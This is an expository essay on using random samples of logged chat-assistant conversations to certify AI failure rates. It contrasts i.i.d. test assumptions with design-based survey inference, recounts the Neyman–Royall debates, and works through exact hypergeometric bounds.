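# Random Sampling of Logged Traffic in AI Audits

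## The assumption that random sampling replaces

Random sampling of logged traffic is used to estimate how often a deployed AI system fails. A company that runs a chat assistant keeps a record of what users typed and what the assistant answered. An auditor picks a few thousand conversations at random from that record, checks each against a rule, and estimates how many conversations in the whole record break it. Financial auditors sample a firm's transactions in much the same way, and the statistical theory is the same as for ordinary population surveys. The method differs from most testing of AI systems because the auditor knows exactly how each conversation was selected. Other statistical guarantees usually depend on an assumption about how the test cases were selected.

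### What a certificate assumes

A *certificate* is a statement that a system's failure rate is below a given number, with a stated confidence, such as "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 responses are unsafe." The 95% describes the testing procedure, which would give a correct statement at least 95% of the time if repeated on many fresh samples.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a programming language for writing such tests, describes the usual method. The tester specifies a distribution of prompts, meaning a set of possible prompts with a probability for each. A program draws N prompts from it, the system answers them, and the tester counts the acceptable answers. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, then turns N and this count into a range for the true probability of an acceptable answer.

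That formula needs the prompts to be *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). If the system fails on a randomly drawn prompt with probability p, the chance that it gets through n prompts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the probabilities requires independence, meaning that the outcome on one prompt does not change the chances on the next, and using the same p each time requires every prompt to come from the same distribution.

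In *Lumos* both things are true by construction, because a program makes the draws. The drawback is that somebody wrote the distribution it draws from. For instance, Chaudhary and colleagues certify that the small open model Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. This result is sound for those prompts, but it doesn't estimate how often the model leaks such information in ordinary use.

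Extending a certificate from the test to ordinary use requires assuming that the system will face the same distribution the tester drew from. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) make this assumption explicit in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They certify judges, which are models that label other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. Their guarantee requires the certification sample and all future deployment samples to share one distribution, so the monitored model's weights, its system prompt and the mix of prompts it receives must all stay the same. The proof assumes these conditions, and whoever deploys the judge has to ensure that they hold.

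The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) distinguishes two ways the assumption can fail. If the test data are not independent, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or never approach it. If new data come from a different distribution, the measured error estimates the wrong quantity. A system's own predictions can cause the second problem. For example, when a program predicts congestion on a network link and operators reroute traffic in response, the prediction stops being true.

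*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures failure rates on 90 prompts, with 9,000 generations per model, and multiplies them by an expected number of queries to forecast incidents. This forecast relies on the 90 prompts being representative of the queries that users send. The paper lists independence among its assumptions, but the multiplication doesn't require it, because expected counts add up whether or not events are independent.

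### Why real traffic gives no such assurance

In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found that individuals changed their behaviour very little. Most people were active on a few days, but there was a long tail of heavy users.

Suppose 3,000 test conversations come from 30 users with 100 conversations each, and each user's conversations are so alike that they all pass or all fail. If conversations fail for 1% of users, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99³⁰, about 74%. The i.i.d. formula gives 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in a trillion. A tester who trusted the formula would take a clean result as near-proof that the failure rate is below 1%, even though a clean result was likely at a 1% failure rate. The case is extreme, but Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *Reliability is a user-specific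 property of large language models* that a tester has to justify assuming that tests are independent, and that running more of them does not make them so.

Dependence also arises within a single conversation. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) accepts independence for benchmark tasks that each start in a fresh session, but not for long coding sessions or extended dialogues, where context accumulates. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) raises the same objection for agents, which carry out a task in many steps, because each step depends on the earlier ones. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), users also rewrite their prompts in response to earlier answers and use a model less after seeing it make mistakes.

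People and programs copy prompts too. Hicke and Tomlinson also examined WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. In its later months, they found large numbers of prompts built from identical templates for tasks such as translation, along with huge spikes in daily volume. A thousand copies of a template don't provide a thousand separate pieces of evidence, whether one operator or many sent them.

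What people use AI for also changes with the calendar. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Programming was more common than gaming on weekdays and less common at weekends, some school subjects declined over the summer, and talk about relationships rose sharply on Valentine's Day. Use also changes more slowly over longer periods. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, tracked the share of conversations in which people express something instead of asking a question or getting a task done. Between a user's first three active months and the last three, that share rose by 9.6 percentage points in Pakistan and 16.2 in Brazil. The share moved almost in step for users who had started in 2022–23 and those who had started in 2024 (a correlation of 0.98), which suggests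 that the cause was something about the period rather than each person's growing experience.

Failure rates change over time, perhaps along with use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) studied several of OpenAI's ChatGPT models and found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while a model was in service than it did between that model and its successor. Changes to the system prompt complicate that comparison. Still, OpenAI's data give testers little reason to assume one fixed distribution for a whole deployment.

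### Drawing from the log

Suppose a company's chat assistant had 10 million conversations in October. The *log* is the stored record of their inputs and outputs. The assistant must never recommend more of a medicine than its label allows, and an auditor wants to know how often it broke that rule. The auditor numbers the conversations from 1 to 10,000,000, uses a random number generator to pick 3,000 different numbers, and reads the conversations with those numbers.

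The *unit* is what the auditor draws and labels. Here it is a conversation, but it could also be a message, a user or an agent's run. The *population* is the finite set of units that the claim is about, here all 10 million October conversations. The *frame* is the list from which the auditor can draw. Here it is the numbered list, which matches the population only if no conversation is missing from it. A *failure* is an output that breaks a rule fixed before the audit, or a conversation that contains such an output. The *failure rate* is the share of conversations in the population that are failures. The *grader* is the person or model that decides whether a conversation is a failure.

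Each conversation's *inclusion probability*, its chance of entering the sample, is 3,000 divided by 10,000,000, or 3 in 10,000. The result is a *probability sample*, in which every unit in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. These chances need not be equal, according to the University of Michigan's survey guidelines. The final certificate might read, "With 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of October's conversations were failures."

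This procedure doesn't require users to be independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 of the 10 million conversations are failures, all from one pharmacy's automated script on a single afternoon. These failures are highly dependent, but each has the same 3-in-10,000 chance of selection as any other conversation, so the sample will contain three of them on average. That average, and the chances of drawing none or ten, would be the same if 10,000 strangers had each met one failure during the month, because the random numbers don't depend on who wrote a conversation or when. Statisticians call this reasoning design-based, and they have long argued over how far it can be used without a model of the data.

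The method in *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden, 2021) assumes that a unit's true value has no direct link with whether the unit enters the audit, once the auditor has accounted for the information already on file. According to the paper, auditors can ensure this if they draw the sample themselves, but if they inherit someone else's sample, they may have to rely on the file containing the right background variables.

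Companies already sample their logged traffic at random for their own purposes. Microsoft's usage study used a random sample of around 144,000 Copilot conversations a day, and OpenAI's researchers sampled user messages uniformly from eligible ChatGPT traffic.

### Four other ways to find 3,000 test cases

The most common alternative is a benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data was available. Such data can be unrepresentative. For example, the mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, and a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.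 Even benchmark makers who sampled at random drew from a range of tasks that they had defined themselves.

Nobody knows how often a benchmark's items, or anything like them, occur in October's log. Zhao gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, about 87% of the answers would be correct. With the proportions reversed, the figure is about 59%. An auditor can't tell from the scores alone which figure applies. Many benchmarks also favour hard cases on purpose, which helps auditors find faults but can mislead them about how often failures occur. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Executive Gov reports that AI 800-3, a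 publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions. Even that broader population is different from the conversations that took place.

Volunteered chats come closer, since real people wrote them, but we don't know who volunteers or which conversations they share. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat heavily over-represents "power" users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that people may hold back their more sensitive uses when they know their chats will be public. In the subset they used, about 67% of conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. If people with a worrying diagnosis tend not to volunteer, dangerous advice about doses will look rare in such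 a collection even if it is common in October's log. Sheahan and Carroll found that failure rates on WildChat were a useful rough guide to rates in ChatGPT, but they could check this only because they had ChatGPT's own traffic.

User complaints are an excellent way to discover that a kind of failure exists, but estimating its rate from them requires knowing the chance that a failure leads to a complaint, and that number is missing. Five hundred complaints about medical advice could mean 500 failures, all of them reported, or 50,000 failures, of which users reported one in a hundred. The chance surely also differs by type of failure. A user may report a rude answer but never learn that a confidently stated dose was wrong. Zhao cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which participants overlooked some of a model's errors, particularly on difficult questions.

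Taking the first 3,000 conversations after midnight on 1 October keeps personal preference out of the selection, because a mechanical rule picks them. The inclusion probabilities are known, but they are 1 for these conversations and 0 for the other 9,997,000. At the month's average pace of roughly 224 conversations a minute, the sample covers about thirteen minutes, and the auditor doesn't know how those minutes differ from the rest of October. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that religion and philosophy rank higher late at night, while work and career lead on desktop computers between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The pharmacy's script ran in the afternoon, so this sample would contain none of its 10,000 failures, and taking the first 30,000 conversations instead would not help.

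### What the method depends on

The random draw takes care of how conversations enter the test. A certificate about October needs four conditions to hold.

The sampling frame must be complete, because a conversation outside it has no chance of selection, however large the sample. OpenAI's researchers excluded temporary chats, business customers' traffic, conversations with file attachments, and all users who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. They say their rates best represent the remaining conversations.

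The company must draw the sample as described. If it draws five random samples of 3,000 conversations and hands over the sample with the fewest embarrassing answers, the inclusion probabilities in the auditor's calculation are wrong.

The labels must be correct. If a grader misses half the failures, the audit will report a true rate of 2 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000. A larger sample will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

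Finally, the claim applies only to the population sampled. The certificate covers 10 million conversations that took place in October, with whatever version of the assistant was running then. Extending it to November's conversations, or to the assistant's next version, requires a separate argument about how traffic and models change.

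## Randomness from the draw or from an assumed model

A statement made "with 95% confidence" depends on a source of randomness, which can be the draw or an assumed model. In *design-based inference*, only the auditor's draw is random. Each conversation in the log has a fixed outcome, unknown until a grader reads the conversation, and every probability comes from the sampling procedure. In *model-based inference*, the outcomes are random. The statistician treats the selected conversations as given and takes every probability from an assumed process that could have produced the outcomes.

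The October certificate is design-based. Survey statisticians have argued since 1934 over whether a random draw is a good enough basis for inference, and most of their arguments also apply to logs of AI traffic.

### Ten samples from five conversations

Suppose a log contains five conversations with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 marks a failure. The true failure rate is 0.4. An auditor who can read only two of them picks a pair at random, so each of the ten possible pairs has a 1-in-10 chance of being picked.

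| Pair drawn | Outcomes | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

The ten sample means in the table add up to 4, so they average exactly 0.4, although no single pair gives 0.4. Statisticians call an estimate with this property *unbiased*. The variance of the ten means, which measures how far they tend to stray from 0.4, is 0.09. This agrees with the general formula (1/n − 1/N)S², where n is the sample size, N is the size of the log, and S² is the variance of the log's outcomes (0.3 here, dividing by N − 1).

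All of this follows from the list of outcomes and the rule that every pair is equally likely. The table would be the same even if one user had pasted the same prompt into conversations 3 and 5 and got the same bad answer twice.

### The log as one result of a process

A model-based auditor of the same log might assume that each conversation fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. An assumed process like this is called a *superpopulation*. Five conversations can pass or fail in 32 different ways, so the real log is one of 32 possible results of the process.

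When the sample is fixed, say as conversations 1 and 2, the sample mean and the failure rate of the whole log both have expected value p across the 32 possible logs. The error therefore has mean zero, and its variance is (1/n − 1/N)p(1 − p), which has the same form as the design-based formula.

This auditor needs no random numbers, since under the model any two conversations are as good as any other two. But the model has to be right. If conversations 1 and 2 took place in the morning, and people ask riskier questions at night, the sample mean will tend to be too low, and the auditor can't detect this from the two outcomes. A careful modeller would add terms for the hour, the topic and the user, but readers of the certificate would then have to accept those terms as well.

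### Neyman and the Italian census

Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued against the view, held by many statisticians in the 1920s, that random selection and careful deliberate selection were about equally good. His main example came from Italy, where the census authorities planned to destroy the original 1921 family sheets but keep about 15% of them for later research. The statisticians Gini and Galvani, who had to choose which sheets to keep, decided to keep those of whole districts, 29 out of 214. They calculated that a random 29 had only about an 8% chance of coming close to the national mean income, so they picked 29 whose averages on seven known characteristics, among them the birth rate, matched those of the country.

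The sample matched the country well on the averages of those seven characteristics. It often matched poorly on the averages of other characteristics, and even more poorly on statistics other than averages.

Neyman traced the trouble to the assumption that mean income varies linearly with the birth rate. Matching on the birth rate ensures the right mean income only if that is true. He plotted the two for the Italian districts, and the relationship was far from linear. He could check this because he had figures for the whole country, which someone with only the sample would not have had.

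He then made up four small populations of nine districts each. The relation was straight in the first and bent further in each one after that. For one selection of four districts, the errors of the Italian estimate were 0, 0.71, 1.43 and 2.14. An estimate designed for stratified random sampling, which draws at random within groups defined beforehand, was off by 0.08 in all four populations. Neyman conceded that one could easily construct cases where the Italian estimate was more accurate, but his point was that its accuracy depended on the relation being straight.

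Neyman proposed calling a sampling method representative if a statistician could assign an interval to every possible sample and have those intervals miss the true value no more often than a limit set in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". He named these confidence intervals. Random sampling met this standard. He wrote that deliberate selection might still give perfect results, but through intuition and luck.

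Neyman's answer to the 8% figure was that random sampling looked hopeless because Gini and Galvani had chosen such large units. Someone who stakes £100 on a single even bet can't predict the result, but someone who makes a hundred £1 bets will almost certainly end within £20 of where they started. For a survey of Polish workers, he recommended drawing from 123,383 small districts of about 250 people each.

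### Royall's case for models

Rao (2011) writes in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* that practising survey statisticians accepted Neyman's approach almost universally. Then in 1970 Richard Royall called for a return to deliberate selection and inference from models. Brewer recalls in *The Third Controversy* that reading Royall's article was like reading Neyman "stood on its head".

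Royall, in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*, explains his position with data on 32 American hospitals. He knew how many beds each hospital had and how many patients it discharged in June 1968. Together they discharged 3.1 patients per bed, so the natural estimate for an unobserved hospital with 400 beds is 3.1 × 400 = 1,240 discharges. Under the model behind this estimate, a hospital's expected discharges are β times its number of beds, for some constant β, and the variance of its discharges is also proportional to its number of beds.

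Suppose, though, that the unobserved hospitals are all in France. Nobody would then use the figure of 3.1, even if the omitted hospitals had been chosen at random. Royall concluded that an inference from observed to unobserved hospitals depends on a belief that the two groups are alike, which a model states openly. He objected to what he called the Randomization Principle, the doctrine that only probabilities created by deliberate randomization are fit for inference, but not to random sampling itself. Applied consistently, the principle would rule out most of statistics, including every study that only observes people. Royall notes that the statistician R. A. Fisher proclaimed it in 1935 and later renounced it.

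A theorem that V. P. Godambe published in 1966 made the design-based position look even stranger. Suppose the auditor of the five-conversation log draws conversations 1 and 3 and finds that 1 passed and 3 failed. The other three conversations could have any of eight combinations of outcomes, and the chance of drawing this pair and seeing these results is 1 in 10 under each of them. Anyone who judges possible logs by how probable they make the data therefore learns nothing about the unread conversations.

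One solution, which Rao and Fuller (2017) describe in *Sample survey theory and methods*, is to ignore part of the data. If the auditor ignores which conversations were drawn and keeps only the result "one failure in two", that result has probability 0.6 if the log contains two or three failures and 0.4 if it contains one or four, so the data are again informative about the number of failures. Neyman's intervals don't need this fix, because their guarantee concerns how often a procedure errs across possible draws and doesn't depend on comparing possible logs.

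### A line that misses the origin

Morris Hansen, who had led the US Census Bureau's work on sampling, replied to Royall in 1983 with William Madow and Benjamin Tepping. They constructed a population that nearly fitted Royall's model. The average of the quantity of interest rose in a straight line with unit size, but the line had a small intercept, whereas under Royall's model it would pass through zero. They drew stratified random samples that favoured the larger units, as business surveys usually do.

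Suppose, for example, that hospitals really discharge 50 patients each plus 3 per bed, and that the average hospital has 200 beds and so discharges 650 patients. If the sample favours large hospitals and averages 400 beds, it will show about 1,250 discharges per hospital, or 3.125 per bed. Multiplying by 200 beds gives an estimate of 625, which is 25 too low. A larger sample drawn in the same way would still give 625, but with a narrower interval, and a large enough sample would give an interval that excludes 650.

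In Hansen, Madow and Tepping's example, with samples of 100, the model-based intervals were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time, but Rao reports that they did so about 70% of the time. Intervals that took the sampling design into account contained it 94.4% of the time. According to Brewer, the departure from the model was undetectable by most standards.

Royall at first recommended sampling the largest units, but by 1973 he preferred *balanced* samples, whose average size matches that of the population. In a balanced sample the hospitals would average 200 beds and the error of 25 would disappear. But balancing works only for variables that somebody has recorded. An auditor can balance a sample of conversations on length, language and hour, but not on whether a person or a script wrote the prompts if the log doesn't record that. A random draw tends to balance both recorded and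 unrecorded variables, and Royall himself gave the prospect of balance as a reason to randomize. He also acknowledged that a model that fits the sample well can fail elsewhere and give badly misleading results.

### Basu's elephants

Randomization can produce absurd results too. In *The Circus Example* (Basu, 1971), a circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Three years ago an elephant named Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer thinks he still is, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this isn't a random sample. They compromise on a draw that gives Sambo a 99-in-100 chance and each of the other 49 a 1-in-4,900 chance, and the draw selects Sambo.

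The owner wants to multiply Sambo's weight by 50, but the statistician insists on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each sampled value by its chance of selection. Sambo's chance was 99/100, so the estimated weight of the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight, or roughly the weight of one elephant. If the draw had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, whose chance was 1/4,900, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

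The estimator is unbiased, even though every estimate the draw could produce is absurdly far from the true total. If Sambo weighs the average elephant weight, w, he contributes 0.99 × (100/99)w = w to the average over all draws. The others contribute 49w, so the sum is the true total of 50w.

Basu's story is a good argument against trusting unbiasedness alone, but a weaker one against random sampling, because the chances in this draw had nothing to do with the elephants' weights. Little (2022), in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm*, treats the story as an extreme and satirical example of how weighted estimators rely on implicit models and can perform badly when those models are far from realistic. An audit that gives every conversation the same chance of selection avoids this problem, since every sampled conversation has the same weight. An audit that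 samples some conversations more often than others runs the risk again.

### The sample the auditor actually has

Royall's example of French hospitals illustrates a more serious objection. Suppose 20% of the conversations in a large log are about medicine, 10% of those are failures, and none of the others are. The true failure rate is then 2%. A random sample of 100 should contain about 20 medical conversations, but about one sample in a hundred contains 30 or more. In a sample with 30, the expected failure rate is 3%.

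A random sample can contain too many medical conversations. In design-based theory the sample mean is still unbiased, because other possible samples contain too few and the errors average out. But the auditor has only this sample. If the log records topics, the auditor can see that it is lopsided, and it seems perverse to ignore that.

Valliant (2025), in *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, gives the formal argument. We know in advance the probabilities with which units enter the sample, and these don't depend on anything we want to learn. Under a widely held principle, statisticians should take such information as given once they have it. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a laboratory uses a good scale or a bad one, the laboratory should report the error of the scale it used, not the average over both. By the same reasoning, once the auditor has the sample, the chances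 of drawing some other sample no longer matter. Larger samples don't remove the difficulty, because the error from imbalance shrinks at the same rate as the interval's width.

Valliant traces the view that randomization is good for design but not for analysis to Fisher's comments on Neyman's paper, but the printed comments don't contain it. Fisher raised doubts about Neyman's theory of intervals and added that these doubts did not affect the value of Neyman's advice on sampling.

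In the medical example, the auditor can easily correct the overall estimate by multiplying the estimated failure rate among medical conversations, about 10%, by their known share of the log, 20%, which gives 2% again. Royall recalls that followers of randomization theory disagreed about whether to base the variance on the group sizes they actually drew, and he credits a model-based analysis by Holt and Smith with showing that they should.

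### Positions in between

*Model-assisted estimation* uses a model to make the estimate more precise but relies on the random draw to justify it. Rao and Fuller trace the approach to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. Kott (2002) credits a 1992 textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman with bringing it to survey samplers.

Suppose a classifier has given a label ŷ to each of the 10 million October conversations, and human graders then give a label y to each conversation in a simple random sample of 3,000. The estimated failure rate is the average of ŷ over the whole log plus the average of y − ŷ over the sample. If the classifier flags 2.0% of the log and 2.4% of the sample, and the graders find failures in 1.8% of the sample, the estimate is 2.0 + (1.8 − 2.4) = 1.4%. This is lower than the graders' 1.8% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged conversations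 than the log.

Even a poor classifier doesn't bias the result, as long as it wasn't trained on the sample, because the second term corrects its average error. A more accurate classifier gives a narrower interval because the differences between y and ŷ are smaller. More general versions also estimate how strongly to adjust, and Rao notes that their intervals remain valid in large samples even if the working model is wrong.

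Little wants every inference to come from a Bayesian model, which begins with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it on the data. But he would choose the model so that its intervals also perform well over repeated random draws, a position often called calibrated Bayes. The model would include language if the auditor sampled separately by language, and a level for users if the auditor sampled users and then their conversations. Little argues that an interval should make sense for the data in hand, if only because people who aren't statisticians read it that way.

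Rao doubts that this works for large official surveys, where statisticians must answer many questions from one sample and the distributional assumptions are hard to check. He also cites T. M. F. Smith, who called the design-based approach "procedural inference" and considered it right for surveys in the public domain. Smith's reasoning suits audits particularly well because the company, a regulator and a worried user can all agree that a draw was random without agreeing on a model of how people use the assistant.

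### The argument for AI logs

The case for applying survey theory to AI logs has four premises:

1. The log is a finite list of conversations.
2. The outcome of each conversation is fixed before the draw.
3. The auditor knows every conversation's chance of selection, and none of these chances is zero.
4. The auditor calculates the estimate and the interval with formulas that suit the draw.

A 95% interval will therefore contain the log's failure rate in at least 95% of possible draws, however the traffic arose. One could in principle check this by listing all possible samples, as in the table of ten pairs, and counting those whose intervals contain that rate. The count depends only on the outcomes and the draw. If the formula reaches 95% coverage for every possible list of zeros and ones, it does so for the October log, whatever mix of users, scripts and holidays produced it.

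Deming makes the same point about buying apples in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*. The top layer is a good guide to the rest only if the apples are well mixed, and the grocer may have put the best ones on top. A statistician who picks apples with random numbers supplies the randomness herself, so it no longer matters how the grocer packed them.

A log with missing conversations is still a finite list, but the certificate covers only the conversations on that list. Valliant counts missing coverage among the factors outside a sampler's control that make models unavoidable.

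The outcomes may not be fixed, because the verdict on a stored reply can change even though the reply won't. In the mid-twentieth century, the US Census Bureau studied the errors its interviewers introduced. Rao recounts that these errors dominated the total uncertainty when there were few interviewers, because each one's mistakes ran in the same direction. Partly for this reason, the 1960 census began to let people fill in forms by mail. A single AI model that grades all 3,000 conversations is like a census with one interviewer. The auditor can keep the outcomes fixed by defining each one as the verdict that this grader would give with these instructions and settings. The certificate then covers what the grader's verdicts are, not whether they are correct.

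Even when every conversation has a known chance of selection, an auditor can't reliably estimate the sampling error if some pairs of conversations can never be drawn together. Suppose a log of six conversations alternates between passes and failures, and the auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to read the odd-numbered or the even-numbered ones. Each conversation has a 1-in-2 chance of selection and the estimate is unbiased, but the sample is either all passes or all failures. The auditor sees no variation and may report an interval of zero width around a wrong answer. Valliant notes that survey samplers often take, say, every hundredth name from a sorted list and analyse the result as if it were some other kind of sample, which he calls "pretend it's something else". They have practical reasons for doing this. Neyman's Polish census records, for example, were bundles of paper covering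 32 million people, and drawing individuals from them at random was practically impossible. A computer can randomly draw 3,000 numbers out of 10 million in an instant, so an auditor of AI logs has little reason to take the same shortcut.

The fourth premise is the easiest to break by accident. Little objects that design-based inference works only in large samples, and he singles out the textbook interval for a proportion, the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The five-conversation log supports his objection. The three samples with no failures give an interval from 0 to 0, and the sample with two failures gives an interval from 1 to 1. These four intervals miss the true rate of 0.4, so the "95%" interval contains it in only six of the ten possible samples. Larger samples can have the same problem. If 1 in 1,000 conversations fail, about 5% of samples of 3,000 contain no failures,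 and the textbook interval for those samples is again 0 to 0.

But Little's objection goes too far for pass-or-fail outcomes, because an auditor who has drawn a simple random sample can use the same kind of counting as in the table to calculate exact bounds that hold at any sample size. The objection has more force for quantities with a few huge values, such as the money users lose by following bad advice. Rao describes simulations with lopsided data in which standard intervals covered the true value poorly even in fairly large samples.

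Someone who raises the objection about the sample actually obtained could accept all four premises and still dispute the conclusion, on the grounds that 95% describes the procedure and not this particular interval. That is true, and an auditor who can see that a sample is lopsided should adjust for it, preferably by a method fixed before the draw. The guarantee still matters in an audit, because unexpected user behavior can't make an auditor who follows the procedure wrong more than 5% of the time.

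### Where a model is unavoidable

Some questions about a log have no purely design-based answer. When conversations are missing or labels are faulty, for example, the auditor must either make assumptions or collect more data. Survey organizations face the same problem when people refuse to answer. They combine the design with a model and try, as Rao puts it, to minimize their reliance on the model.

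Small groups are another case. Suppose 5,000 of October's 10 million conversations were in Welsh. A random sample of 3,000 will contain one or two of them on average, and about 22% of such samples will contain none. To say anything useful about Welsh without drawing more Welsh conversations, the auditor has to assume that failures in Welsh conversations resemble failures in other languages. Statistical agencies do this for small districts and call it borrowing strength. The US Census Bureau was using models for small areas in 1947, according to Rao and Fuller.

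Models are also necessary when nobody drew the sample at random, as with volunteered chats. One approach estimates the chance that each conversation was volunteered, then treats those chances as if they came from a real draw. Little calls this pretending to have a probability sample, and the results are only as reliable as the model of who volunteers.

The last case is any claim that goes beyond the log, such as a forecast for November, because November's conversations had no chance of entering October's sample. Deming distinguished between using a survey to describe a population and using it to learn about the causes that produced that population, and a forecast is the second kind of use.

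## What a simple random sample of a log proves

In the October audit, every possible set of 3,000 conversations has the same chance of becoming the sample. Survey statisticians call a sample drawn this way a *simple random sample*. It isn't quite "i.i.d. from the log". People often say it is, but the mistake does no harm.

Draws are independent if the auditor puts each conversation back before drawing the next. Each draw then has a 1 in 10 million chance of picking any given conversation, whatever came before, so the draws are i.i.d. from the distribution that the log defines. However, the auditor has about a 36% chance of drawing at least one conversation twice, which wastes work.

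When an auditor samples without putting conversations back, each draw changes the odds for the next. In the log of five conversations with two failures, the first draw has a 2/5 chance of being a failure. If it is, the second has only a 1/4 chance. Both draws are therefore failures 10% of the time (1 of the 10 possible pairs), compared with 16% if the draws were independent.

Dependence between users is a problem because nobody knows its form, but the auditor creates the dependence between draws by sampling without replacement, and so knows its form completely. This dependence also makes the estimate more precise. In the five-conversation log, the variance of the sample mean is 0.09 without replacement and 0.12 with it. Wassily Hoeffding proved a more general result in 1963, which Bardenet and Maillard (2015) restate in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*. For any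 continuous convex function f, the expected value of f(sample total) is no larger without replacement than with it. Many standard bounds on sampling error come from limiting the expected value of an exponential of the total. Exponentials are convex, so any bound derived this way for independent draws also holds for a simple random sample.

### From a count to a bound

Suppose the log of N conversations contains M failures, a number the auditor doesn't know. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The sample of n conversations is one of C(N, n) equally likely sets, and C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) of those sets contain exactly x failures. The chance of finding x failures is therefore

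P(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n).

This is the *hypergeometric distribution*. Since the auditor knows N and n, the only unknown in it is M.

Suppose the grader finds no failures among the 3,000. For each possible value of M, the auditor can calculate the chance of drawing a clean sample. If the log contained 5,000 failures, 22% of samples would be clean, so the result gives little reason to rule that number out. If it contained 20,000, only 0.2% would be clean. The chance first drops below 5% at 9,980 failures, so the auditor rules out that number and everything above it. The auditor then reports with 95% confidence that at most 9,979 of October's 10 million conversations were failures, just under 1 in 1,000.

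If the grader finds k failures in the sample, the auditor calculates the chance of finding k or fewer for each possible number M of failures in the log. The bound is the largest M for which that chance is at least 5%. Statisticians call this inverting a test. The bound is below the true M only if the sample contains so few failures that, under the true M, the chance of finding that many or fewer is below 5%. So fewer than 5% of possible samples lead to a false certificate, whatever the true M is.

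The method is called "exact" because it needs no large-sample approximation, but its error rate can be well below 5%. If October's log contains 5,000 failures, the bound is never wrong, because even a sample with no failures gives an upper bound of 9,979.

An auditor who wants both a lower and an upper bound runs a test for each, usually allowing a 2.5% error on each. Thirty failures in a sample of 3,000 then give an interval from about 0.68% to 1.42%, or roughly 68,000 to 142,000 conversations in a log of 10 million. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) traces this approach for finite populations to papers from 1973 and 1987. It improves on the approach by choosing, for each possible number M of failures in the log, the shortest range of sample failure counts that has at least 95% probability. The resulting intervals have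 the smallest possible average size.

### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger number

Hoeffding's best-known inequality, also from 1963, is easier to use than the exact method. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the chance that the sample mean differs from the log's mean by ε or more in a given direction is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with n = 3,000 gives ε = 0.022. If the sample contained no failures, the auditor could certify only that the failure rate is below about 2.2%, or about 223,000 conversations.

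Serfling (1974) tightened the inequality for draws without replacement. His version replaces n with n/(1 − (n − 1)/N), which helps when the sample is a large part of the log. October's sample is 0.03% of the log, so the bound falls by only 34 conversations. For a sample of 3,000 from a log of 6,000 conversations, the bound would fall from 2.2% to 1.6%, but the exact method would give a bound of four conversations, or 0.07%.

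| Method, after no failures in 3,000 | Most failures the log could contain | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, without replacement | 9,979 | 0.10% |
| Exact, independent draws | 9,980 | 0.10% |
| Bernstein's inequality | about 26,600 | 0.27% |
| Serfling's inequality | about 223,410 | 2.23% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | about 223,450 | 2.23% |

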